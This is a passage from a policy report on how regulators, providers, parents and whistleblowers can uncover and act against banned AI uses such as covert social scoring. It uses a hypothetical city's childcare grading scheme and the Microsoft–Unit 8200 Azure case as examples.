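If a deployment has an app or a website, an outsider can examine the part that runs on their own device. They can route a phone's traffic through a computer that records it, see which servers the app contacts and what it sends, and read the permissions it requests. If Veldmar's childcare app started asking parents for the names of their social media accounts, an outsider could see this immediately, but not what the city's server then did with the names.

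Servers leave some public traces too. Public logs of websites' security certificates include the names of machines, so an entry for "llm-test" might suggest that the city runs its own language model. Administrators also sometimes leave the software that runs open-weight models exposed to the internet without a password. An outsider who finds such a machine would learn only which model the city has, and should not go on to use it, since doing so without permission is a crime in many countries.

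Physical surveillance is easier to examine from outside. Cameras have makers and model numbers, and their manuals describe what they can do. If a camera's maker advertises face matching, there is reason to ask the city whether it has switched that function on, though many owners leave it off.

An authority that can copy the whole installation can also test it. Suppose an inspector invents two families that are identical except that one has two parking fines, and runs each through Veldmar's program 50 times because the model's answers vary. If the family with fines gets a D or an E 40 times and the other family 5 times, the fines are lowering the grade. This test is more reliable with a downloaded model, because the file on the server stays the same until someone replaces it, while a provider may change or withdraw a rented model before the inspector arrives.

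### Inspections and document demands

Market surveillance authorities normally check products such as toys and electrical goods, and the AI Act gives them the same powers over AI systems. They can demand documents and data, visit without warning and enter business premises. The details depend on national law. A 2024 draft of the Danish act, published by Folketinget, let inspectors carry out technical examinations, bring independent experts and call on the police for help. It also let them publish their decisions in Article 5 cases.

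ATP, the Danish pension body that also administers Udbetaling Danmark, accepted in its consultation reply that the authorities needed wide powers to demand information and inspect without a court order. It asked for clear criteria on when and how they could use those powers, and for guidance on inspections that involve both the AI Act and the GDPR. ATP has an interest because it could be inspected itself, but the guidance would help inspectors too. Veldmar's file would concern two authorities, and without an agreed procedure each could wait for the other to act.

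Most cases will probably start with a letter. When Digitaliseringsstyrelsen investigated the filtering of text messages, it wrote to Telenor on 31 October 2025 and asked the company to explain the filter, any stored messages and employees' access to them. It sent TDC the same questions that month, and closed the Telenor case six months later. If an authority asks Veldmar about its queue, Veldmar may sincerely but mistakenly answer that a clerk decides everything. So the letter should also ask for evidence that does not depend on anyone's understanding of the system, such as access logs, the program's code and a copy of the queue before and after the April run.

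Some countries may not have an authority in place to send the letter. EU countries had to name their authorities and a single contact point by 2 August 2025. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament, found only eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. Denmark still had no supervisor for the transparency rules in August.

The count is a poor measure of capacity because it leaves out staff and money, and because a country can have a working authority without appearing on the list. If a country has no working authority, the data protection authority is the better place to go. It already exists, can investigate the same facts, and has experience with cases of this kind.

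### Choosing a sector or waiting for complaints

An authority can wait for complaints or choose a sector and inspect organisations that nobody has accused. Denmark's digital regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections under the Article 5 bans in September 2026. Its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) lists telemarketing among the inspected sectors.

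Telemarketing is a sensible place to look because call centres record every conversation and some software on the market rates the speakers' mood. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, tracking call-centre employees' emotions by voice breaches the ban on emotion inference at work, but tracking customers' emotions does not. The same product can therefore be legal or illegal depending on whose voice it analyses. Employees may never learn that it analyses their voices too, so a regulator could wait a long time for a complaint.

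Data protection authorities also choose themes for their supervision in advance. NJORD Law Firm's *The Danish Data Protection Agency steps up supervision of employee monitoring* says that Denmark's agency is concentrating in 2026 on organisations that use new technology, including access logs, GPS tracking and AI, for monitoring and control. MLex's *Swedish privacy watchdog to focus on AI, child protection, law enforcement* reports that Sweden's agency chose the public sector's use of AI and law enforcement tools as priorities for the year. In November, Computerworld's *Disse offentlige myndigheders brug af AI er kommet under lup* (2026) reported that two Danish public authorities had to answer questions about their use of AI, including data protection and their employees' rights.

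Waiting for complaints takes little effort and brings in cases where somebody feels harmed. But it mostly finds schemes that people can see and victims who know how to complain. The authority would not find out about Veldmar's families as long as their letters gave them no hint of the scheme. Inspection by sector does not depend on a victim noticing anything, but it is slow. If a country has 300 cities and the authority can visit ten a year, Veldmar has a 1 in 30 chance of a visit in any year.

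If each reply takes half a day to read, the authority can question all 300 cities by letter in 150 working days. It should ask factual questions, as in a provider's sign-up form, such as which data the city uses to rank childcare applications and which department first collected that data. It could then visit the cities whose answers look odd, plus a few chosen at random, because a city that lies will make its answers look normal.

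Inspectors can also use a sector campaign to estimate how common illegal scoring is, which they can't do from complaints. If they visit 40 randomly chosen cities and find illegal scoring in two, the rate among all the cities is probably around 5%, though a sample that small leaves a wide margin of error.

### What would expose the childcare scheme first

In Veldmar, the evidence would probably come from parents talking to each other. The childcare office always ranked families by application date, and as far as the parents know, it still does. They can check this by comparing their letters.

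Suppose the 90 families graded D or E were spread evenly through the queue. About 60 of them would have been among the first 400, and the city would have offered their places to families further back, down to about number 470. So the family ranked 310th was refused while families who had applied later got in. If 20 parents picked at random compared their application dates in a group chat, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the 60 was among them, and that parent would very likely find a later applicant with a place.

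This would prove only that the city did not follow the order of application. The city may give priority to siblings or to children with disabilities, so the parents' next step is to ask for their data. If they write in early July, the answer is due in early August and should contain the fines, the posts and the grade. They can complain to the authority the same month. If the authority took six months, as Digitaliseringsstyrelsen did with the telecom companies, it would finish in February, before the next grading run in April. If the city used the full three months to answer, the decision would come around the time of the run or just after it. The parents should then ask the authority to order a halt while it investigates.

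The other means would be slower or depend on luck. A reporter could ask for the impact assessment, but only if something had drawn attention to Veldmar. The registers and contract notices would probably show nothing, and an outsider could learn little from the city's servers. An inspection would settle the matter within days, but an inspector would first need a reason to go there.

The order would be different for a scheme with no public rule to compare its decisions against. If Veldmar had always ranked families by an undisclosed points system, the parents' dates would prove nothing, and a sector inspection would be the best hope. If its police used the model to sort residents' posts by political opinion, nobody would receive a letter. An investigator would then do best to start with the paperwork, as the researchers who found Clearview did, and ask the police which companies had sold them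 data and what they had bought.

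## Reports from insiders

Someone at the town hall wrote the code that sends families graded D or E to the back of the queue, and a manager approved it. Both know what the grades are for and what happens to the families, even if the program keeps no log and the model runs on the city's own server. If the people affected by a scheme are never notified, an insider may be the only person able to describe it.

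The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in its 2024 study of workplace fraud that 43% of cases came to light through a tip, and that employees gave about half of those tips. Tips may matter even more at Veldmar, because its accounts add up, while fraud tends to leave accounts that don't.

### Who in Veldmar knows what

| Person | What they can supply | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
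| Programmer | The instruction to the model, the list of data fields, the rule that reorders the queue | Whether anyone checked that the scheme was legal |
| Childcare clerk | Written orders on handling D and E families, how often staff overrule a grade | Which data produced the grade |
| Traffic department's records officer | The request for parking fines and the reason given for it | What the childcare office did with the fines |
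| Purchasing officer | The contract and the purpose the city stated to the provider | That the purpose later changed |

The programmer has the strongest evidence, because the reordering rule connects the grade to the lost place. The clerk knows how staff review cases in practice, which files rarely record. If the city argues that a person decides each case, the clerk can largely rebut this with an email telling staff to spend no more than a minute on each family. The records officer knows only that the fines went somewhere unusual, but that is enough to start an inquiry.

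A report is much easier to use if the insider gives dates and separates what they saw from what colleagues told them. An instruction from a January trial proves little about the real run in April, so the programmer should say which version the city used on which families.

The insider often doesn't need to take any files. A market surveillance authority can demand documents and copy a server, so the insider may only need to name the folder that holds the rule and warn that the office deletes old copies of the queue after 90 days. The inspector can then collect the originals, which the city will find harder to dispute than a screenshot. Journalists have no such powers and usually need the insider to supply a document, so going to the press is legally riskier.

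### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

On 24 November 2025 the AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool. The European Commission says it is for people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), these people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies.

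Insiders can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The AI Office posts questions and news of the case to a secure inbox, where insiders can answer without giving a name. This is a big improvement on an anonymous letter, because the investigator can ask for missing details, such as the date of the run.

According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and states within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case. It has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to report what it has done.

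According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the insider's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and it gave limited advice on the channel's policies. It thought the framework promising but could not verify how the protections work in practice.

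The AI Office does not seem to have published how many reports it has received or what became of them. AI CERTs, a weak source that sells AI certificates, says the Commission's similar tool for digital markets received 20 reports in 2024, but found no figure for the AI Act tool by early 2026. If the AI Act tool attracts similar numbers, it will miss most illegal deployments.

### Why Veldmar's programmer needs a national channel

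A national authority supervises Veldmar's program, so the AI Office would normally be the wrong place for the programmer to report. If the childcare staff had used the model maker's own chatbot, the AI Office would be the supervisor, but it is less clear whether a clerk could use the whistleblower tool. The Commission's page on the tool mentions only people connected to providers. However, its page on complaints refers to "providers or deployers", and the Latvian central bank's guide, *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, also lists deployers of systems the AI Office supervises. On that reading, the clerk could use the tool.

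AIWI notes that the AI Office tells people whether they have come to the right place and refers other cases to national channels, so an insider who makes the wrong choice can still be redirected. But this can cause a delay. Fourteen working days is almost three weeks, and an insider who writes just before the April run may get the answer after the families have lost their places.

Someone at the model's provider could use the tool to report Veldmar. Suppose a reviewer flags the city's account and a manager drops the matter to keep the contract. The reviewer meets the tool's requirement of being connected to a provider of a general-purpose model. The provider may have broken no duty of its own, so the AI Office would most likely pass the case to the national authority.

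The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires every member state to name authorities that accept reports from insiders. These authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days, keep the insider's identity confidential and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. An authority that cannot handle a report must forward it to one that can. In Denmark the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, runs the general scheme, and the ministries of justice and defence run separate ones for the two intelligence services. A Danish report about social scoring sent to Datatilsynet would therefore still have to reach Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, which enforces the ban on the practice.

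### Legal protection in the EU

Since 2 August 2026 the EU Whistleblower Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch's guide to how the two laws fit together lists employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers among those the Directive protects. Insiders must have reasonable grounds to believe, when they report, that the information is true and concerns a breach the Directive covers, but they need not be right. Further conditions depend on how they choose to report.

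| Route | When the insider is protected | In Veldmar |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Whenever the general test is met. The Directive encourages this route if the organisation can fix the problem and retaliation is unlikely | The city's own channel, which any organisation with 50 or more workers must have. Countries may exempt municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants |
| External | Whenever the general test is met. The insider does not have to report internally first | The national authority |
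| Public | Only if an authority failed to act in time, or the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or an external report would risk retaliation or stand little chance of working | A newspaper |

If the programmer went straight to a newspaper in May, a court might well find that the third row did not apply, since losing a childcare place is serious but hardly an emergency. That could change if the programmer knew that the IT department planned to wipe the server, because under the Directive the risk that evidence will be destroyed is a reason to doubt that an authority could act.

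An employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish a protected insider for reporting. If it does any of these things, it has to prove that it had another reason. Colleagues who helped and relatives who work for the same employer are also protected. An insider who reasonably believed that a disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause. However, the Directive does not excuse a crime committed to get the documents, such as hacking into a manager's mailbox.

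Insiders had less protection before August. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning that they had no legal protection against retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement by reporting. The gap was smaller for scoring and surveillance because the Directive already covered privacy and personal data, as the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) noted. A programmer who reported Veldmar in May 2026 as a breach of data protection law was probably protected, but one who mentioned only Article 5 might not have been. AIWI argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because it was a product safety law, but an insider would have had to risk their job to test that argument.

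It is still sensible to mention both laws in a report. The Directive works through national legislation, so if a country's act lists the EU laws it covers, an insider should check that the AI Act is among them.

Classified material is a large exception, because the Directive leaves national security to the member states and does not change their secrecy laws. A police analyst who finds a banned live face recognition system described in secret files has a breach to report, but could face prosecution for uploading the files to the AI Office or giving them to a reporter. It would be safer to see a lawyer first, then report the breach without the files, through a channel approved for secrets if the country has one. An analyst at an intelligence agency has weaker grounds for a report, because the AI Act's national security exemption usually applies.

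### The United States

The United States has no single whistleblower law for the private sector. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal law protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of illegal acts.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects AI company employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents when they report a danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The definition, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.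 A model that tracks protesters or grades tenants for a paying customer does none of these things, regardless of how many people it harms. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

An insider in California who sees a model being used for surveillance therefore has to rely on the state's older general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. It protects any employee who reports to a government agency or a superior what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes it for excluding contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety work, and for capping the fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, although a dismissed employee can also sue for damages. New York's law also covers contractors, and it protects reports of substantial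 dangers to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

A proposed U.S. federal law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would do more. The bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, defines an "AI violation" to include any breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. Because it covers use, and its definition of an employer includes almost any business and not just AI developers, it could protect a clerk at a housing company that scored tenants in breach of federal housing law. It also covers contractors. An insider who won a retaliation claim would get their job back, double their lost pay, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights.

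The bill still has gaps for surveillance. If nobody has broken federal law, it protects only people who report that a company failed to respond to a danger to public safety, public health or national security, a list that omits privacy. Much of the surveillance at issue between Anthropic and the Pentagon, such as buying Americans' location data, may be legal. If an AI company's engineer with a security clearance learned that analysts were running a model over such data in breach of the contract, the agency would say that the work served national security, and the engineer would have only a broken contract to report. An existing law might help, because it protects defence contractors' staff who report an abuse of authority related to a contract, but it does not cover work for intelligence agencies. The engineer's best option would often be to tell the employer, which can at least end the contract.

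Congress has moved slowly. Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 1792* shows that in June 2026 the bill had six cosponsors and was still with the Senate committee that had received it 13 months earlier. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, a bill with a much better chance of becoming law because Congress passes one every year. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked that bill in July over the war with Iran. Grassley's separate bill lapses in January 2027, when a new Congress takes office, unless both chambers pass it first.

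Insiders could also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Securities law may protect an employee who reports that a company misled its investors, for example by telling them that it bans surveillance customers while knowingly serving one. The SEC also pays rewards, which Grassley's bill would not do, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes. The FTC enforces consumer protection law, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years after the chain's system wrongly marked customers as shoplifters. The FTC has no comprehensive whistleblower programme, but a bipartisan bill of October 2026, announced in the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), would create one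 with protection and rewards.

### Retaliation and contracts

Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most disputes over retaliation are like this one. The burden of proof can therefore decide the case, so the rule that makes the employer prove its reasons may help an insider more than a large fine would. These laws protect people who report a breach, but they may not help those who protest at work, as the employees Microsoft dismissed in 2025 had done.

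Companies can use contracts to silence people without dismissing them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now bars covered companies from using contracts or policies to stop employees reporting catastrophic risks or violations of law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The federal bill would stop employers from making people waive their rights, but Sayidali and colleagues warn that it does not clearly treat taking back shares as retaliation. They suggest adding one sentence to clarify this, which seems an easy improvement, since shares can be worth far more than a salary.

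Veldmar's programmer has no shares to lose, so the more realistic fear is a poor reference in a town with one large employer. That kind of retaliation is difficult to prove under any law.

### Mistaken reports and other people's data

Some insiders will be wrong. A clerk who opens a spreadsheet of graded households may not know that the families are invented and the program is only being tested. Others will report out of spite or to hurt a competitor. NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines, found that in 2023 organisations confirmed just under half of the internal reports they investigated. Most of the reports concerned ordinary misconduct at work, and an unconfirmed report is not necessarily false. Still, if reports of covert scoring or surveillance were confirmed at anywhere near that rate, insiders would be far more reliable than the hypothetical provider's screen, where 1.6% of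 flags were real.

The Directive protects people who make honest mistakes and requires countries to penalise those who knowingly make false reports. An anonymous liar is unlikely to be caught, so the authority's main defence is to check a detail of the report before it acts. If an insider names a file and a date, the check may take one letter.

Raw counts of reports mean little without such checks. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

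An insider's report can further harm the scheme's victims. In 2020 a leaked list from Karakax, a county in China's Xinjiang region, gave officials' reasons for detaining 311 people, such as wearing a veil or applying for a passport. It was some of the best evidence of how the region's mass detention worked. It also named the detainees' relatives and neighbours, more than 3,000 people in all, many of whom the same police could still detain.

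If Veldmar's programmer copied the whole queue onto a memory stick and lost it, 600 families' fines and complaints would be exposed. The instruction to the model, the list of data fields and the reordering rule are stronger evidence than the queue and contain no personal data. If an investigator needs examples, two or three records with the names blacked out should be enough. The Directive obliges authorities to delete personal data that are plainly irrelevant to a report, and journalists would do well to follow the same rule.

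### Building a channel people will use

Insiders are hardest to protect when the evidence reveals who they are. If only three people in Veldmar have seen the instruction to the model, an authority that quotes it in a letter to the city narrows the suspects to those three. The authority can avoid this by requesting the same documents from several cities at once, as part of a sector campaign, so that officials in Veldmar have no reason to think anybody talked.

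Companies face the same problem internally. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month and inform the board every quarter. Informing the board keeps a manager from quietly burying a report. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who wrote a report, and that restricting the channel to a small group makes the writer easier to guess. It also worries about who runs the channel, because in-house lawyers owe their duty to the company and an executive might be the subject of the report.

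A company that wants to hear about prohibited uses should open its reporting channel to contractors and to staff outside the safety team, such as salespeople who know what a customer plans to do. Someone outside the chain of command should receive the reports, and the reporting form should ask for facts.

Providers could also accept reports from their customers' employees. A message from Veldmar's programmer naming the city's account would let the provider find the 600 requests in minutes, without screening other customers' requests. Under the Directive, though, a supplier is neither the employee's own organisation nor a competent authority, so the programmer would probably have no protection for that report. A provider that offers a reporting form should explain this risk on the first page and link to the national authority, so that insiders can report there first.

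## From a suspicion to a decision

Suppose Veldmar's programmer reports the childcare scheme to the national authority and also fills in the provider's form. The provider now knows which account to look at and what the city does with the grades. This is a far better lead than a flag, but it is still one person's word. Ignoring a true report would let the city send another 90 families to the back of the queue next April, while acting on a false one could hurt families by cutting off an office that did nothing wrong.

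### Building the file

The provider should first copy the records. If it normally deletes requests after 30 days, those from the April run will be gone by the end of May. Staff should copy only this account's requests, note who copied them and why, and compute a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that the provider can show months later that the evidence is the same. If the childcare office deletes old copies of the queue after 90 days, April's copies will be gone in July, a few weeks after the refusal letters go out. On the day it opens the case, the authority should order the city to keep them.

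Next, the provider needs a second source that does not depend on the first. Three newspapers that quote the same leaked memo count as one source. The provider's logs are not an independent check on the programmer's report, because the programmer wrote the software that sent those requests, and a programmer with a grudge could have sent them without the office knowing. Evidence from outside the IT department would be better, such as council minutes, a refusal letter or a clerk's email.

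The provider should write to the city only after that. The letter should include at least one question the provider can already answer, such as how many families the program processed in April. If the city answers "none" but the logs hold 600 requests, the provider has reason to doubt the other answers. The letter should not repeat the programmer's wording, because that could reveal who wrote the report. If an authority is planning an unannounced visit, the provider should delay the letter, because it would give the city time to delete the queue.

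Staff then check the evidence against each part of the rule. The table compares what a provider needs to enforce its own terms with what an authority needs to impose a fine.

| What has to be shown | Provider, under a clause that bans scoring people by social behaviour | Authority, under Article 5(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The city graded people on their behaviour | The instruction to the model and a dozen requests | The same, plus proof that the families were real |
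| The grade led to worse treatment | Not needed | The queue before and after grading, and the refusal letters |
| The treatment was out of context or out of proportion | Not needed | Why each department collected its data, and what the families lost |
| The city was at fault | Not needed | Probably intent or negligence |
| The city had a chance to reply | Whatever the contract promises | A legal right to a hearing, then a court |

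If a provider thinks a breach is more likely than not, its contract will usually let it act. A customer could still sue over an unjustified closure, so the provider should keep the file after closing the account.

An authority has to prove every row. EU courts give companies the benefit of the doubt when they review cartel fines, which also rise with turnover, and they would probably do the same for Article 5 fines. In its 2023 Deutsche Wohnen ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection authorities may fine only intentional or negligent infringements, although the offender need not have known that it was breaking the law. The AI Act lists intent and negligence among the factors for setting a fine. If the courts extend the ruling to the Act, an authority could order a city to stop without proving fault, but would have to prove at least negligence to fine it. That should not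 be hard with Veldmar, since a city has lawyers and the Commission's guidelines describe a scheme very like its own.

### Microsoft's first review

The fullest public example of a company taking these steps involves Microsoft and Unit 8200, the Israeli army's equivalent of the American NSA. The case concerned Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, as much as AI.

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP), using internal Microsoft data, reported that the Israeli military's use of Azure had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. It linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200 and reported that the military used Azure to compile intelligence from mass surveillance, including phone calls and text messages. *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, a later AP story published by SecurityWeek, recounts these findings.

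Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to find more facts. In May, after interviews with dozens of employees and a search of documents, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

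### The Guardian's report

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two partners, including +972 Magazine, published a much more specific allegation. +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to these sources, the unit had kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, then moved to a separate area of Azure, designed with Microsoft's engineers, and began storing the calls of millions of Palestinians. Its commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 to win support for the move.

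The documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. The journalists compared this to about 200 million hours of audio, a conversion from storage size rather than a count of recordings. They said they could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

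Three intelligence sources told the journalists that officers had used the calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. After publication, the army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

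### The second review

Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consultancy. The company explained that the new allegations were more precise than the earlier ones and that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had used only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened any of the customer's files. They had found evidence that "supports elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions and their storage and AI services.

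The table compares the main allegations with what Microsoft has published.

| Allegation | What the journalists relied on | What Microsoft has published |
|---|---|---|
| The military stored large amounts of data in the Netherlands | Leaked Microsoft documents | Evidence that it used storage there |
| It used Microsoft's AI services | Internal Microsoft data | Evidence that it did |
| The files were recordings of phone calls | Microsoft and intelligence sources | No finding, because nobody opened the files |
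| The calls came from the civilian population at large | Intelligence sources | No finding |
| Officers used the calls to plan airstrikes | Three intelligence sources | No finding since May 2025, when it reported no evidence of harm |

Microsoft confirmed the two allegations for which the journalists had relied on its own documents. Its confirmation is therefore less independent of the reporting than it looks, and mainly shows that the leaked documents were genuine. The account of what the files contained still rests on the word of intelligence officers. An army could fill the same space with drone footage, so the storage bills alone would have given nobody reason to suspect phone calls. The bills became useful once somebody had named a unit, a country and a type of data, because the story could then be checked against them, and it was consistent with them.

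This was enough for Microsoft to act under its terms, although it was careful about what it claimed. The AP reported that Smith had announced evidence of a breach, but the message to employees mentions only evidence supporting parts of the press report. The company seems to have been blunter in private. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* cites The Guardian's account that Microsoft told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms. An authority that had to prove mass surveillance would have needed more evidence than Microsoft did.

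### Could Microsoft have found it alone?

Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Those commitments explain why Microsoft could not access the calls themselves, but they are a weaker explanation for what its first review missed, since that review ended three months after the AP had linked Azure to mass surveillance and to Unit 8200. The blind spots Microsoft listed in May do not explain the miss either, because the storage was on its own cloud in Europe and the bills were in its own accounts.

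In May 2026 Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft Israel was leaving after an internal inquiry into the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry, and that several managers responsible for governance had also left. According to the newspaper, headquarters believed that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used its systems, and had extended the inquiry to other military units. Microsoft declined to comment. If the account is right, a review based on interviews would have relied partly on people with a reason to say little. Investigators of a large customer should therefore start with the billing records and interview the sales team afterwards.

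### What changed after the cut-off

Microsoft disabled only some of the ministry's services. It would not tell the AP how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. An Israeli security official said the army's operational capabilities had not been damaged. Berger (2025) reports in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that Israeli media quoted military officials who said the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data beforehand.

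More than a dozen employees had lost their jobs or faced arrest after protesting against the contracts. In August 2025, protesters broke into Smith's office. But employees had been objecting publicly for months before the company confirmed part of what the press had reported. Hossam Nasr, one of the employees it fired, called the September decision a significant win, though he said it left most of the contract intact.

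On 7 May 2026 EFF, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. Microsoft published its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June. The factual findings had not changed since September, but the report adds that Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticised the report because nobody had examined the data and because it does not mention the departures in Israel.

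Microsoft also announced five changes. It will review national security deals more closely before signing them, look at how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States, revisit its policies when circumstances change, give staff more guidance, and let them report concerns about the use of its technology anonymously. The clearance review could matter most, because an engineer sworn to secrecy by a foreign government may be unable to warn headquarters. None of the changes would let the company see what a customer stores.

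Leaks have continued to supply evidence of possible surveillance. On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the complaint relies on a whistleblower's internal records, which Amnesty's Security Lab examined. The groups say that Dutch servers handle the app's security and login functions, and that permit holders must confirm their return to the West Bank with a selfie that includes their location. They also cite a technical review that found the app capable of round-the-clock tracking, but they do not claim to have proof that anyone uses it that way.

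Microsoft answered that it does not monitor customers' workloads because of data protection, and that it would respond to regulators. The Israeli unit behind the app says it complies with national privacy rules. Ireland's regulator was already waiting for Microsoft's answers to a similar complaint. Both regulators can demand records that Microsoft's investigators chose not to open. But Microsoft is probably only a data processor, so the complainants may struggle to hold it responsible for the app's purpose.

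### Choosing a response

Closing the account is often a poor first choice. If Veldmar answers the letter honestly and agrees to stop, a warning may be enough. The provider should then name the clause, say what has to change and ask for written confirmation. It can check compliance by watching for the same instruction next April, without anyone reading a family's file.

If the answer is vague, the provider could block the grading program and leave the rest of the account running, so that the city can still translate letters and sort invoices. Microsoft did something similar when it disabled particular subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Blocking one program is fairer than closing the account but easier to evade, because the city's programmer could reword the instruction within minutes.

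A suspension stops everything for a fixed period while the provider investigates. It makes sense if the harm is about to happen, for example in the last week of March. It would achieve little in May, because the city has already graded this year's families and will not run the program again for eleven months. Permanent closure is for customers who lied, carried on after a warning or built their whole product around the banned use.

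The provider can also notify an authority. This is its only option that could help the 90 families, since a provider cannot give anybody a childcare place. The AI Act does not seem to oblige a model's maker to report a customer's breach of Article 5, so the contract should reserve the right to report one. The notice can contain the instruction, the dates and the number of households, without any family's data. The provider should send it before it blocks anything, because otherwise the city may remove evidence from its files before the inspector arrives.

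### What an authority can demand and order

A national authority can inspect Veldmar and copy its program. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the makers of general-purpose models. If these fail, it can demand information, test the model, require corrections and ask a company to restrict or recall the model. Failing to answer a request, or answering it inaccurately, can lead to a fine, so an official in Veldmar has good reason to ask the IT staff before writing that no AI is in use.

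National authorities can order the operator of a banned system to correct or withdraw it within at most 15 working days. Except in urgent cases, they must first give the operator at least ten working days to respond. If the authority that received the parents' complaint reached its view in mid-February, it could allow both periods in full and still stop the April run. It probably cannot allocate childcare places, so the families would have to challenge their refusals separately, using the authority's decision as evidence.

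The order matters more to the families than the fine. Dutch News' *10 Dutch councils fined for spying on Muslim communities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined ten local councils a total of €250,000 for unlawfully monitoring Muslim communities. That is an average of €25,000 per council, which a city could pay out of its office budget. Larger fines can take years to collect. In Ireland a court has to confirm each privacy fine, and The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion has been paid so far.

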